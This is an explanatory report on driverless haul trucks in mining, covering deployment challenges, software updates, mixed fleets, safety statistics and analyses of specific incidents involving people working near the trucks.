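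One mine abandoned its automated loaders before completing the project. Its main tunnel was a spiral with ramps branching off it, so the loaders had to make tight turns. Human drivers had forced the machines round, sometimes hitting the walls. The automated loaders kept a safety margin and stopped whenever they came too close to the walls. They worked as designed, but the tunnels were outside their operational design domain. A suitability assessment should reveal this kind of mismatch before a company buys the equipment.

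Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, succeeded in automating its loaders on the third attempt. While preparing for the change, staff realised that it would affect every job underground, because people could no longer enter or pass through areas where the loaders were running.

The manufacturer kept experts at Northparkes, and operators gave the designers a continually updated list of problems and requests. For example, loaders hit the walls while operators steered them remotely. The machines already had laser scanners for driving themselves, so the designers used them to warn operators about nearby walls and, if necessary, to apply the brakes. Dust on the cameras and scanners also made the automation fail. While the designers looked into cleaning mechanisms, the crews found a way to dump water on the sensors.

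Haight and Burgess-Limerick also heard that loader projects need strong support from the top of the company, because production inevitably drops for a while during installation. Each extra round of tests can postpone the return to normal output, so managers have a reason to cut the stages of deployment short.

### Software updates

The results of acceptance tests apply to one version of the software. After an update, the mine is running software that nobody has tested on its roads, and it may have faults that the old version didn't. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention a software error that let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a load at a closed crusher. They don't link the error to an update, but an update could introduce a similar one, and staff might not notice until someone tried to tip there.

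An error in the central control software can affect every truck at once, whereas a driver who misunderstands a rule affects only one. A mine can try new onboard software on a few trucks first, but this is harder with the central software because a single installation directs the whole fleet.

Functional safety means making safety-related control systems reliable enough for the risk they must reduce. In its advice on functional safety, the Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends treating a software change much like a small installation. It advises mines to approve the change in advance and use access controls to limit who can install it and when. Staff should then log the change, review it and repeat the acceptance tests.

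Mines will also have to keep training staff and checking their competence as the systems change, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). A driver who has learned to read permission lines on one display could misread a redesigned one.

Mines put considerable effort into testing updates themselves before installing them. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that this was partly because manufacturers tell them little about the changes. If a supplier explains that an update only affects how trucks queue at a crusher, the mine can concentrate on testing queuing and the functions connected to it. But if the supplier says only that the update improves performance, staff have no good reason to skip the tests of braking, lost radio links or mode changes.

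These tests are useful, but they can't fully replace the missing information. Staff can test only the situations they think of, and a fault that occurs once in a million trips is unlikely to appear in a few days of trials. Better information from the manufacturer would help staff choose which situations to test.

### Mixed fleets

A working mine that starts with a few driverless trucks still needs its manned trucks to meet its production targets. It can keep the two in separate zones, as BHP planned to do at South Flank, or run a mixed fleet. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends separating driverless machines from manned operations where possible.

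Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote someone at a mixed-fleet mine that needed to convert 82 trucks. The mine mixed driverless and human-driven trucks because it wanted to introduce the driverless ones as fast as it could, and because its haul routes were too complex for two separate fleets. Both reasons are practical, and neither implies that mixing is safer. Starting with only a few driverless trucks limits the harm they can do, but it also means that each one meets many human drivers on shared roads.

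A new Australian coal mine partly separates its driverless and manned trucks. The driverless trucks carry overburden and the manned trucks carry coal, using different excavators and dumps but sharing the main haul roads. This keeps the two fleets apart where trucks reverse and manoeuvre, but they still meet on the long stretches where trucks can travel fastest. The mine was designed to use both fleets, so the mix won't disappear as the rollout progresses.

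Suppliers also use the term "mixed fleet" for machines of different makes, as at Roy Hill. Epiroc's chief executive, Helena Hedblom, reported strong demand for such systems in 2024. AusIMM's *IMARC 2025 productivity and innovation spotlight on automation* quotes her count of more than 3,450 driverless machines of various brands by the end of that year. Combining makes is mainly an engineering problem, because engineers can adapt the software to each truck's steering and brakes. They have much less control over what a human driver does.

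### Beyond the large open pit

The trucks have already moved into other climates. They work in the deserts of Chile and Western Australia and on the soft, snowy roads of the Canadian oil sands.

Quarries are at an earlier stage. They generally use smaller trucks, so each driver they replace was moving less rock and the cost of the equipment is spread over fewer tonnes. But Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite simulation studies suggesting that automating smaller trucks could bring even greater productivity gains. Equipment World has reported Caterpillar's first deployment of a driverless 777, one of its smaller haul trucks, in quarrying. In June 2026, Heidelberg Materials, a German building-materials company, ordered Epiroc's system for a quarry in Australia, according to Cassels (2026), in *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry*. The order doesn't yet show that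 the system works there.

Epiroc announced in September 2026 that it also plans to bring automated trucks from underground mines to the surface (Edstrom, 2026, *The Evolution of Epiroc's Deep Automation Solution*). Satellite signals don't reach underground tunnels, and mines usually clear people out of the areas where automated machines run. Success underground is therefore limited evidence of how the trucks will cope with rain, dust and other traffic in an open pit.

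BHP aims to extend automation to more large pits at its iron-ore mines in Western Australia. In 2022 it expected about 85% of ore haulage to be autonomous by the end of its 2027 financial year. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reported that the only exception would be the Yandi mine, which was nearing the end of its life. A mine that will soon close has little time to recover the cost of conversion.

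| Change | Status | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless hauling across a whole pit | In production | Escondida Norte |
| Two makes of truck under one system | In production | Roy Hill |
| Soft, snowy roads | In production | Canadian oil sands |
| Smaller trucks in quarries | First deployment reported | Caterpillar's 777 |
| Epiroc's system in a quarry | Ordered in June 2026 | Heidelberg Materials |
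| Epiroc's underground trucks at surface sites | Announced in September 2026 | No site named |
| About 85% of BHP's ore haulage in Western Australia | Target for the 2027 financial year | All sites except Yandi |

All of these changes keep the trucks on land that a mine or quarry controls. A company would keep some of that control on a long private haul road between a mine and a port, because it could still set the rules and fit transmitters to its vehicles. But a road 100 km long has 200 km of roadside to fence or watch, and people with no training could enter wherever a public road or track crosses it.

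Public roads would be a much bigger step. The largest haul trucks are too big for them, so a company would have to automate a different vehicle. The company would also lose the control a mine has over other drivers and the road, so its trucks would depend on their sensors to avoid everyone else. Years of safe hauling inside a mine would be weak evidence that those sensors were good enough, because the mine's other controls had prevented many of the encounters that would have tested them.

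## Are driverless trucks safer than trucks with drivers?

Driverless trucks are clearly safer for the people who used to drive them, because those people are no longer in the cab. The trucks probably also hit other machines less often, but the evidence comes from mining companies' own records, and the most striking number isn't reliable. There is no known official record of a driverless haul truck killing anyone, but the trucks haven't yet worked enough hours for that to prove much.

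### Jimblebar before and after

The most detailed comparison comes from BHP's Jimblebar mine. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) reviewed the mine's incident database for the 2014 to 2018 financial years, when driverless trucks replaced the manned ones, and found 998 incidents involving haul trucks. The yearly rate for the whole site fell from about 590 per million truck hours to 51, a drop of 91%.

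Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat that 91% drop, but it depends on yearly rates that don't fit the paper's other results. The five rates are 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours, yet the paper gives an average of 921 for the whole period. An average over all the hours worked can't be higher than the highest yearly rate. The yearly rates are more doubtful than the average, because 998 incidents at a rate of 921 would take 1.08 million hours, which agrees with the paper's total of over a million.

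Even if the figure of 51 is correct, it comes from a mine where almost no drivers remained who could be injured. Jimblebar switched entirely to driverless trucks in November 2017, five months into the 2018 financial year, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*.

Comparing the two kinds of truck over the whole period is more useful. Manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer. The difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% fewer incidents to 1% more, assuming incidents happen independently.

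The totals don't show the much larger differences between types of incident. Dividing the paper's counts by its rates gives about 585,000 manned hours and 499,000 driverless hours, and dividing the count for each type by those hours gives its rate. Some incidents appear in more than one row, because the paper sorts them both by what happened and by the hazard involved.

| Recorded at Jimblebar | Manned: count | Manned: per million hours | Driverless: count | Driverless: per million hours |
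| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |
| Injuries | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Slides or lane departures | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| Conflicts with clean-up machines | 3 | 5 | 66 | 132 |
| Conflicts with light vehicles | 15 | 26 | 5 | 10 |

The fall in injuries is the clearest result. Drivers mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks, from driving on rough roads, sitting for long hours and being jolted when heavy loads drop into the truck's tray. The three people injured around driverless trucks were all technicians, one of whom put a hand into a spinning lidar unit.

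The disappearance of right-of-way breaches is also convincing, because the control system decides which driverless truck goes first. Drivers at Jimblebar had to remember who had right of way, and sometimes they forgot or didn't see the other truck.

Contact with other machines fell by 71%, but part of the drop may come from a change in reporting. Many of the incidents with manned trucks involved an excavator hitting a truck or loading it too hard, and people still operate the excavators. A driver jolted in the seat has good reason to report it, but a driverless truck has nobody in the cab to feel the jolt.

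Other categories may make driverless trucks look worse than they are. The software detects when a driverless truck crosses the edge of its lane, whereas a manned truck could drift a metre sideways on an empty road without anyone recording it. The rise in conflicts with clean-up machines, such as the dozers that work around an excavator, may have a similar explanation, although people and driverless trucks also work closest together around these machines. The light-vehicle counts are too small to support a conclusion.

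Counting only the incidents filed under health and safety would also have missed some that involved driverless trucks. When Pascoe searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, some that he knew about were missing. Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents under "financial" impacts, presumably because there was no one in the truck to hurt.

The comparison has the advantage of using one mine, but the two kinds of truck did much of their work at different times. The operation began in 2013, so a larger share of the manned hours came from its early years, when roads, crews and procedures were new. Staff also had to clear objects off the roads for the driverless trucks, which would have helped human drivers as well.

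Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was the first study of its kind. It appeared twelve years after the first commercial fleet began operating.

### The companies' own comparisons

Rio Tinto has reported a much wider gap, with about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual sites. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who reproduce the figures, warn that the sites may differ in other ways, since most of the autonomous ones are in Australia. Some of the tenfold difference could come from newer pits, wider roads or stricter training.

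Rio Tinto must also be using a narrow definition of a near miss. Jimblebar's system detected 135 possible collisions between a driverless truck and another machine. That is about 271 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate.

Very few events meet such a high threshold. Rio Tinto runs more than 360 driverless trucks in the Pilbara, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. If each truck works 6,000 hours a year, a rate of 0.27 per million hours means one near miss about every 20 months across the fleet. A couple of unreported events would change that rate considerably.

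Near misses often go unreported. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Vehicle Interactions Heading in the Wrong Direction* (2021) lists 52 collisions at the state's open-cut mines in twelve months, but only five near misses. Vehicles almost certainly come close to each other more often than they collide, so the regulator probably heard about only a small fraction of the near misses.

Driverless trucks can reduce under-reporting because they record what happens around them. In 2018 a replay from a truck in Western Australia showed that a light vehicle had passed less than 10 m in front of it, which the driver had told no one. Better recording would raise the number of incidents counted at autonomous sites, so the true gap could be wider than in Rio Tinto's figures. It is impossible to tell whether the figures overstate or understate the gap without knowing how each site collected its reports.

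In BHP's *Western Australia Iron Ore update* (2022), Brandon Craig, then head of the company's iron-ore business in the state, told investors that driverless trucks at Jimblebar had "resulted in 75% fewer collision incidents" than at its non-autonomous mines. This claim is harder to check because Craig gave no counts, hours or dates and didn't define a collision incident. The figure is close to the 71% fall in contact with other machines at Jimblebar, but it comes from comparing different mines, and Jimblebar may have had better roads than the older ones.

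BHP also reported that events with the potential to kill someone fell by 65% across the same iron-ore business between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, and attributed this partly to automation. Automation can only have accounted for a small part of the fall. In 2022 just over 30% of the business's 220 or so trucks were driverless, and those at Jimblebar were already running when the period began. Even if the driverless trucks had eliminated every such event from their share of the work, the total would have fallen by only about 30%. BHP was also fitting anti-collision technology to other vehicles during those years.

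These are still the main public comparisons. In March 2024 Burgess-Limerick and colleagues relied on the same figures from BHP and Rio Tinto when they described the trucks' collision risk as markedly lower. No newer comparison with counts and hours appears to have been published. The evidence consistently favors driverless trucks, and the rules that keep them off each other's road sections give a good reason to believe they are safer, but how much safer is much less certain.

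### An empty cab protects only the driver

A driverless truck can be safer because it crashes less often, or because nobody is inside when it crashes. The empty cab helps even if the truck drives no better than a person.

In May 2018, a driverless truck in Western Australia slid on a ramp and rolled onto its cab side with no one in it. In August that year, a driver in the same state lost control of a loaded truck going down a ramp, hit an earth bank and died, as WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes.

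Drivers also die when the ground fails under them, and the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has recorded several recent cases. In MSHA's *January 29, 2024 Fatality* (2024), a truck went over the edge of a stockpile and overturned. *November 5, 2024 Fatality* (2024) describes a driver who died when the ground gave way and the truck fell down an embankment. In *September 8, 2025 Fatality* (2025), a contractor's truck overturned onto its cab while tipping its load at the top of a stockpile. A driverless truck might have fallen in all three places, but no driver would have been inside.

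Removing the driver does not by itself protect a surveyor on foot or a supervisor in a pickup. The truck's weight is just as dangerous to them whether or not anyone is driving, so they are safer only if the system prevents collisions.

Many of the people who die in truck collisions at surface mines are in light vehicles. Burgess-Limerick, in *Human systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction*, counts 34 deaths in these collisions since 1990. In 24 of them, a truck drove over a light vehicle that was parked nearby (11 deaths), waiting at an intersection (6) or moving at an intersection (7). MSHA reports that in one American accident, a 340-ton haul truck ran over a van carrying nine miners and killed two of them. MSHA's *Preliminary Report* (2017) records another death in a light-duty truck.

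*Key insights for the successful implementation of proximity detection and collision avoidance* (2024) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of mining deaths each year result from failures of the controls on vehicle interactions. Automating the haul trucks takes their drivers off the roads, but people still drive the graders, water carts and pickups. An injury rate that includes haul-truck drivers can therefore fall sharply even if the risk to everyone else stays the same.

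### Has a driverless truck killed anyone?

The best official evidence comes from Western Australia, where the mines regulator publishes short summaries of serious incidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle entered the path the system had cleared for a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. None of the summaries they reproduce describes a death or a serious injury.

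According to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), two operators were exposed to potentially serious injury in 2019 when their trucks moved as they were boarding. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also describe a "plausible fatality scenario" in which someone drives in front of a truck, trusting it to stop, but the road is too slippery for it to stop in time.

In *Milestone* (2022), Caterpillar goes beyond the official records and reports nine years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work) involving its trucks, more than 550 of which had the driverless system. Jimblebar's trucks were Caterpillar's, so the claim implies that none of the three technicians injured there missed a shift. Caterpillar doesn't explain how it collected reports from its customers or whether it counted injuries to people in other vehicles.

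Records from other countries add less evidence. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 US incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment, but very few American mines had such equipment. They could get detailed incident descriptions only from Australia. In 2022, MINE magazine reported 177 driverless trucks in Canada and 33 in Chile, so outsiders couldn't study accidents in these sizeable fleets in the same way.

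China matters most, because about two thirds of driverless haul trucks now work there. Chinese local governments investigate deaths at mines and publish reports, even when only one person died. For example, the Fushun Emergency Management Bureau's *抚顺望花西露天矿山回填土方工程“10·11”一般车辆伤害事故调查报告* describes how a bulldozer with a driver ran over and killed a site guide in October 2025. A death caused by a driverless truck could lead to a similar report, but none is known. Such reports are easy to miss on local government websites, so not finding one is weak evidence that no one has died.

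Serious injuries are harder still to rule out, since they attract less attention than deaths and many countries don't publish them individually.

### What zero deaths can show

The calculation for a small pilot fleet also works for deaths across the whole industry, with hours in place of truck-years. If there have been no deaths in T hours, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate per hour up to:

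r = 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be anywhere below it.

No one publishes the total hours that driverless trucks have worked, but GlobalData's fleet counts allow a rough estimate. The truck-years in the table below come from averaging each pair of successive counts, then adding 1,500 truck-years for the small fleets before May 2020, including 1,200 for Australia. The estimate assumes that each truck works 6,000 hours a year.

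| Fleet | Truck-years | Hours worked | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, to July 2025 | 5,200 | 31 million | 9.7 |
| World except China, to July 2026 | 9,200 | 55 million | 5.4 |
| World, to July 2026 | 14,200 | 85 million | 3.5 |

The last row is valid only if no one has died in an accident involving a driverless haul truck in China, which is the least certain part of the record. The limits are also somewhat too low, because GlobalData's counts include autonomous-ready trucks, which may still have drivers.

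The death rate for manned trucks is just as uncertain. Meech estimates that two or three operators are killed each year worldwide. NIOSH puts the number of active haul trucks above 90 tons at more than 48,500. If each truck works 6,000 hours a year, the total is about 290 million hours, which gives 0.7 to 1.0 deaths per 100 million hours. This rate is probably too low. Meech's estimate leaves out people killed outside the cab, and MSHA recorded two driver deaths in the United States alone in 2024, although those trucks may have been smaller.

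The rate of fatal incidents appears to have been higher in Western Australia. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul-truck incidents there between 2000 and 2012. If the state averaged 1,000 large haul trucks over those 13 years, which is a guess, the rate was 6.4 fatal incidents per 100 million hours. With 2,000 trucks, it would be 3.2.

How much the driverless trucks' record tells us about their safety depends on which of these rates we use. The driverless fleet outside China has worked 55 million hours without causing a death. At 1 death per 100 million hours, manned trucks working the same hours would have caused about half a death on average, with a 58% chance of none, so the driverless record would be unremarkable. At 6.4 deaths per 100 million hours, manned trucks would have caused three or four deaths on average, with only a 3% chance of none, so the record would be fairly good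 evidence that driverless trucks kill fewer people.

Manned operations can also go a long time without a death. Craig told investors that BHP's iron-ore business in Western Australia had gone 11 years without one, and most of its trucks still had drivers. Even if the business had run 220 trucks throughout, they would have logged under 15 million hours, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 21 deaths per 100 million hours.

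Driverless trucks would need to run 300 million hours without a death to bring the upper limit on their death rate down to 1 per 100 million hours. That would take about six more years at the fleet's July 2026 size, and the result would be convincing only if outsiders could be confident of hearing about every death in China.

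## What goes wrong when people work among the trucks?

People get into danger around driverless trucks mostly when they misjudge where a truck will go next or whether it can move. Often the truck is working as designed, but someone nearby expected it to do something else.

The main evidence comes from Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who examined 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents in Western Australia from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered a truck's cleared path and the truck braked, but seven of these still ended in a collision. The manned vehicles were dozers, graders, water carts, service vehicles and light vehicles. In ten other incidents, trucks skidded on wet roads, and another ten incidents began with a mechanical or electrical fault. A few were one-offs, such as a lightning strike that made a truck's tyre explode.

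The summaries are more useful for learning how incidents happen than how often they happen. The system at one mine, Jimblebar, detected 135 possible collisions in about five years, so the 18 incidents summarized for the whole state over eleven years must be a small selection. Seven of the 18 were collisions, which is a suspiciously high share, probably because so many near misses go unreported.

### The water cart at Jimblebar

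On the night shift of 16 August 2014, a driverless truck was hauling waste at Jimblebar. According to WorkSafe Western Australia, a control-room operator directed it to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop that would bring it under the excavator's bucket. Staff had released the intersection and the loop for use in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground, put up signs or told other drivers what it was for.

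A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a site awareness screen for following the truck's route, but didn't know that the truck was about to turn. The driver realised too late to get out of the way, and the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

The truck detected the cart, but it was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. From that speed, a truck needs roughly 32 m to stop on a good road, and the cart was also moving towards it. If the cart was travelling at 30 km/h, for example, it would have covered another 39 m in the 4.7 seconds the truck needed to stop. With no other warning, the truck would have had to detect the cart from more than 70 m away to stop in time.

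Haight and Burgess-Limerick count this among the 18 cases of a manned vehicle entering a truck's path. That is correct from the control system's side, since the system had cleared the route and the cart was on it. From the driver's seat, the truck turned across the cart's path at a junction that didn't look like one. The important mistake came earlier, when someone released the loop without marking the ground, but the category makes all 18 incidents sound like driving errors. WorkSafe lists the missing markings as a direct cause and the driver's limited awareness only as a contributory one.

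Even lanes that staff have set up properly can surprise people. At Jimblebar, lanes could switch from one side of an excavator to the other, so a truck could arrive where a dozer had been working safely a few minutes earlier. An operator who wasn't watching the display would not expect it.

### Reading the screen

The site awareness screen should prevent these surprises, but only if the driver finds the right information and interprets it correctly while still watching the road. The summaries include four cases in which this went wrong, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give the dates.

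| Date | What the driver did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2014 | Looked down at a screen between the front seats while approaching a junction | Light vehicle and truck stopped about 4 m apart |
| January 2015 | Couldn't find the truck's permission line and zoomed out to look for it | Light vehicle and truck stopped 5 to 10 m apart |
| March 2016 | Saw the truck on the screen and judged that there was room to continue | Water cart and truck collided |
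| June 2019 | Misread the truck's position on the map at night | Water cart stopped 3 m from the truck |

These mistakes need different remedies. Mounting the screen higher would have helped the driver in December 2014, but not the one in March 2016, who had seen the truck and misjudged the gap. Site conditions also contributed. In June 2019 a light tower shining into the water cart's windscreen made the intersection hard to see, so the driver relied on the map. The junction in the December 2014 case did not meet the mine's own traffic rules, and staff were already rebuilding it.

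A screen also gives drivers another task at intersections, where they most need to know a truck's route but also most need to look outside. In January 2015 the driver saw the truck's lights, then looked down to search for the permission line. By the time the driver looked up again, the truck was turning towards the vehicle.

Drivers can also find it hard to match the map to the real road. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, describe a workshop on driverless haulage with nine people from the industry. Participants said a driver could see a locked work area on the screen but might struggle to tell where it was on the ground. They suggested projecting its edges with lasers, showing them in augmented-reality glasses, or using an audible signal.

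Western Australia's mines department warned about this kind of problem in a 2014 safety bulletin, which Pascoe, McGough and Jansz summarise in *A Multi-Industry Analysis of Human-Machine Systems* (2022). The department's concerns included people who misinterpreted information from the system, didn't understand it well enough or failed to keep to clearance zones. Pascoe and his co-authors argue that automation removed people's exposure to driving the trucks "and transformed what remained". The screen cases fit that description, because nobody had to read a permission line when every truck had a driver.

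### Trusting the truck to stop

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its abilities justify. The most likely example in the summaries is from January 2018, when a light vehicle passed less than 10 m from a truck. The truck was approaching an intersection with its permission line showing a right turn. As it slowed and began to turn, the light vehicle came from the opposite direction and kept going, so the truck braked to a stop. The mine's rules required the light vehicle's driver to give way, but the driver didn't give way, stop or report the incident.

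Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably saw the truck and counted on it to stop, because a haul truck 10 m away is hard to miss. That is plausible, but the summary includes no explanation from the driver, who could instead have been distracted or have misjudged the truck's speed. The driver didn't report the incident, but that doesn't settle the question, since someone who made an honest mistake might also have kept quiet.

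Participants in Hassall's workshop thought over-trust was a realistic risk. They considered it plausible that someone would park in a truck's way and expect the controls to prevent a collision. Someone might also assume that trucks would keep to the existing wheel tracks, although the system can change their route.

Experience around the trucks isn't always bad for safety. The same participants described light-vehicle drivers who learn to take corners without crossing the trucks' permission lines, and eventually to do it without checking the screen. They wanted to encourage this because it prevents unnecessary stops. But a driver who has stopped checking the screen could cross a line by mistake when a lane moves.

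A good safety record can make over-trust worse. Each time a truck stops for someone, that person has more reason to expect it to stop the next time. The truck's brakes are supposed to be a backup in case the driver of another vehicle fails to give way. If drivers rely on the brakes instead of giving way, the brakes become the only protection, and they may not stop the truck in time on a wet road.

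### Recovering a stopped truck

When a driverless truck stops and can't continue, someone may have to go out and drive it away. Mines call this recovery. It brings a person to a machine that normally runs without one, and it requires changing the truck's operating mode.

On 3 October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at a Western Australian mine. The mine set up a single lane so that other driverless trucks could get past. A worker then arrived, started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided.

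The truck's site awareness system took time to start broadcasting after the restart. Until it did, the approaching truck received no information that the vehicle beside its lane was now moving. The worker had no indication in the cab of the delay and couldn't see the other truck approaching from behind. When the recovered truck moved into the lane, the other truck was too close to stop. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, each piece of equipment worked as intended.

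A simple interlock might have prevented the collision by keeping the truck from moving until other machines were receiving its position. A green light in the cab would be cheaper, but it would protect people only if drivers waited for it.

Taking manual control can go wrong in more ordinary ways. In June 2014 a person in the cab to calibrate a truck apparently switched it to manual mode by accident, and fifteen seconds later the truck drove up onto an earth bank. In February 2018 a worker drove a truck a short distance during an inspection and parked it, but it rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the worker may have been out of practice. People at driverless mines get few chances to drive haul trucks, and may have to do it mainly when something has already gone wrong.

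### The trucks that moved during boarding

The near miss on 29 December 2019 also began with a recovery. A trailer that provided part of a mine's wireless network failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand.

The trucks had stopped because manned vehicles nearby had lost their network connection. Staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost connection and couldn't restart on their own, but the trucks were still connected.

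The safety zones, or "bubbles", around those manned vehicles were holding both trucks in exception mode, so the trucks could restart once the bubbles disappeared. Staff then told people to switch off the vehicles in the area. While the operators were approaching the trucks, someone switched off the last vehicle that had lost the network, and its bubble disappeared. The trucks still had their last instruction and nothing was in their way any longer, so they sounded their horns twice and drove forward.

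One operator got into the cab, braked and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

| What happened | What staff believed | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trucks stopped | They had lost the network | Nearby manned vehicles had lost it |
| People switched off the manned vehicles | No truck could restart by itself | The vehicles' bubbles were holding the trucks |
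| The operators walked up to the trucks | The trucks would stay still | They were in exception mode and could restart |

The staff were wrong about the network, so switching off the vehicles, which would otherwise have been harmless, had the same effect as telling the trucks to go. This could happen without anyone making a reckless decision.

The operators didn't check the trucks' mode lights, and WorkSafe Western Australia thinks earlier network problems may have made them less alert to the danger. It also lists as a factor that the trucks didn't detect a person about to board. The bubbles don't cover this case, because they protect people only while they are near a working vehicle. Hassall's participants suggested giving people on foot their own bubbles.

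### Incidents since 2021

No similar public collection of summaries appears to cover the years since May 2021, so later cases come mainly from the press.

The closest match to the boarding incident happened in August 2023 at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. Australia's Mining Monthly, a trade magazine, first reported it that November in *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* (2023) and later gave the sequence of events in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*. A driverless truck was in position near a manned excavator when the trucks lost communications. The excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. Communications came back as the operator was returning, and the truck began to reverse. The operator couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck hit it. No one was hurt.

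In both cases, someone was outside a cab near a stopped truck when the condition that had stopped it cleared and the truck started moving again. Queensland's mines inspectorate told mines to review their procedures for starting up after an outage.

Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, said the Goonyella collision involved no equipment defects. Jason Hill, a safety representative for the Mining and Energy Union, called it a failure of safety systems. Both can be right, because the equipment may have worked as designed while the design and the mine's procedures together allowed a truck to reverse towards an excavator whose operator was out of the cab.

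Less is known about two accidents at Escondida in Chile in August 2025. Cambero and colleagues reported that, according to the workers' union, a driverless truck had hit a shovel and another had overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries. Without an account of the moments before the collision, it is impossible to tell whether it resembled what happened at Goonyella.

### Looking beyond broken parts

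Haight and Burgess-Limerick use the 2018 recovery collision and the 2019 boarding incident to argue that mines can't find all the risks by asking what might break. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method of this kind, analysts list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and work out the consequences.

Analysts applying the method to the 2019 network would identify the communications trailer as something that could fail. They would expect the trucks to stop, which looks safe, so they could reasonably end the analysis there. But the danger came from what people did after the trucks had stopped. The trailer's failure alone didn't make any truck move, though it does mean that Haight and Burgess-Limerick aren't quite right to say that all the systems in this incident functioned as designed.

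System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with control instead. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT, and it has four main steps:

1. Decide which losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Look for reasons why a person or machine might act that way.

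Even when all the equipment works, someone can create a hazard by failing to take a control action, choosing the wrong one, or acting at the wrong time. Hassall and colleagues tried checking for these errors at their haulage workshop. One action they examined was pausing or suspending a truck before approaching it.

| Problem with the action | Example from the workshop |
| --- | --- |
| It doesn't happen | Someone presses the button but the truck gets no command |
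| It is the wrong action | Someone picks the wrong truck, or unpauses one instead of pausing it |
| It comes too early | The truck stops too close to another vehicle or an intersection |
| It comes too late | The truck hits another machine or an earth bank |
| It comes in the wrong order | Someone approaches a faulted truck before suspending it, relying on the control room and the mode lights |

The unsafe control action in 2019 was that the operators didn't have the trucks suspended before approaching them. The fourth step of STPA is to ask why trained people would do that. They believed the trucks couldn't restart, they didn't look at the lights that could have shown them they were wrong, and previous outages may have made this one seem routine.

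Training and clearer lights could make that mistake less likely. A stronger change would be to require someone to release each truck deliberately after any nearby network fault. Both trucks would then have stayed where they were when the last vehicle was switched off, even though the staff had misunderstood the situation. A similar rule could have kept the truck at Goonyella still until someone had checked on the excavator operator. Such rules would also reduce production, because trucks would wait for a release after every outage, including the many when nobody was near them.

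STPA can still miss a dangerous action, because analysts examine only the control actions they think to list. Suspending a truck before approaching it is an obvious one. Switching off a parked light vehicle is easier to overlook because it doesn't look like a command to a truck, but it set the trucks moving in 2019. The workshop's STPA table for haulage doesn't include it.

The workshop's failure mode analysis came closer. Participants had applied it to people's tasks as well as to equipment, and for escorting a visitor they listed a vehicle turning off its bubble too early. So the older method can find this type of problem if analysts ask what people might do wrong. Haight and Burgess-Limerick are right that a list of broken parts is not enough, but what analysts ask may matter more than which method they use.

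Hassall and colleagues compared STPA with three other methods in workshops on haulage, underground coal mining and a processing plant. All four produced similar information, so the workshops don't show that STPA is better overall. Participants rated STPA the hardest to learn, at 3.25 out of 5 for ease, compared with 3.78 for a standard hazard review. It came second for effectiveness, with 3.83, but the four scores were only 0.26 apart. The project also failed to collect the haulage group's ratings. Each method had only about 75 minutes, and the groups didn't finish every analysis. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several.

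The haulage workshop took place on 25 May 2021, nearly 17 months after the trucks moved and the day after the date on WorkSafe WA's report. Some participants may already have known about the case, so the workshop was not a test of whether STPA could have predicted the boarding incident.

Even a complete STPA wouldn't show how often people will approach a truck without suspending it. The participants gave that action high priority because the person could be run over, not because they knew how common it was. Incident records don't show the frequency either, because when someone forgets to suspend a truck and it stays still, there is usually nothing to report.

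## What happens when the road, the network or the map changes?

A driverless truck can follow its permission line on a mapped road and still meet conditions it can't handle. For example, rain may make a ramp slippery, a wireless mast may fail, or a crew may tip a pile of rock that isn't on the map yet. Staff at BHP's Jimblebar mine reported 432 driverless-truck incidents between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, and changes like these were the main hazard in more than half of them.

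| Main hazard | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Wet or slippery road | 116 |
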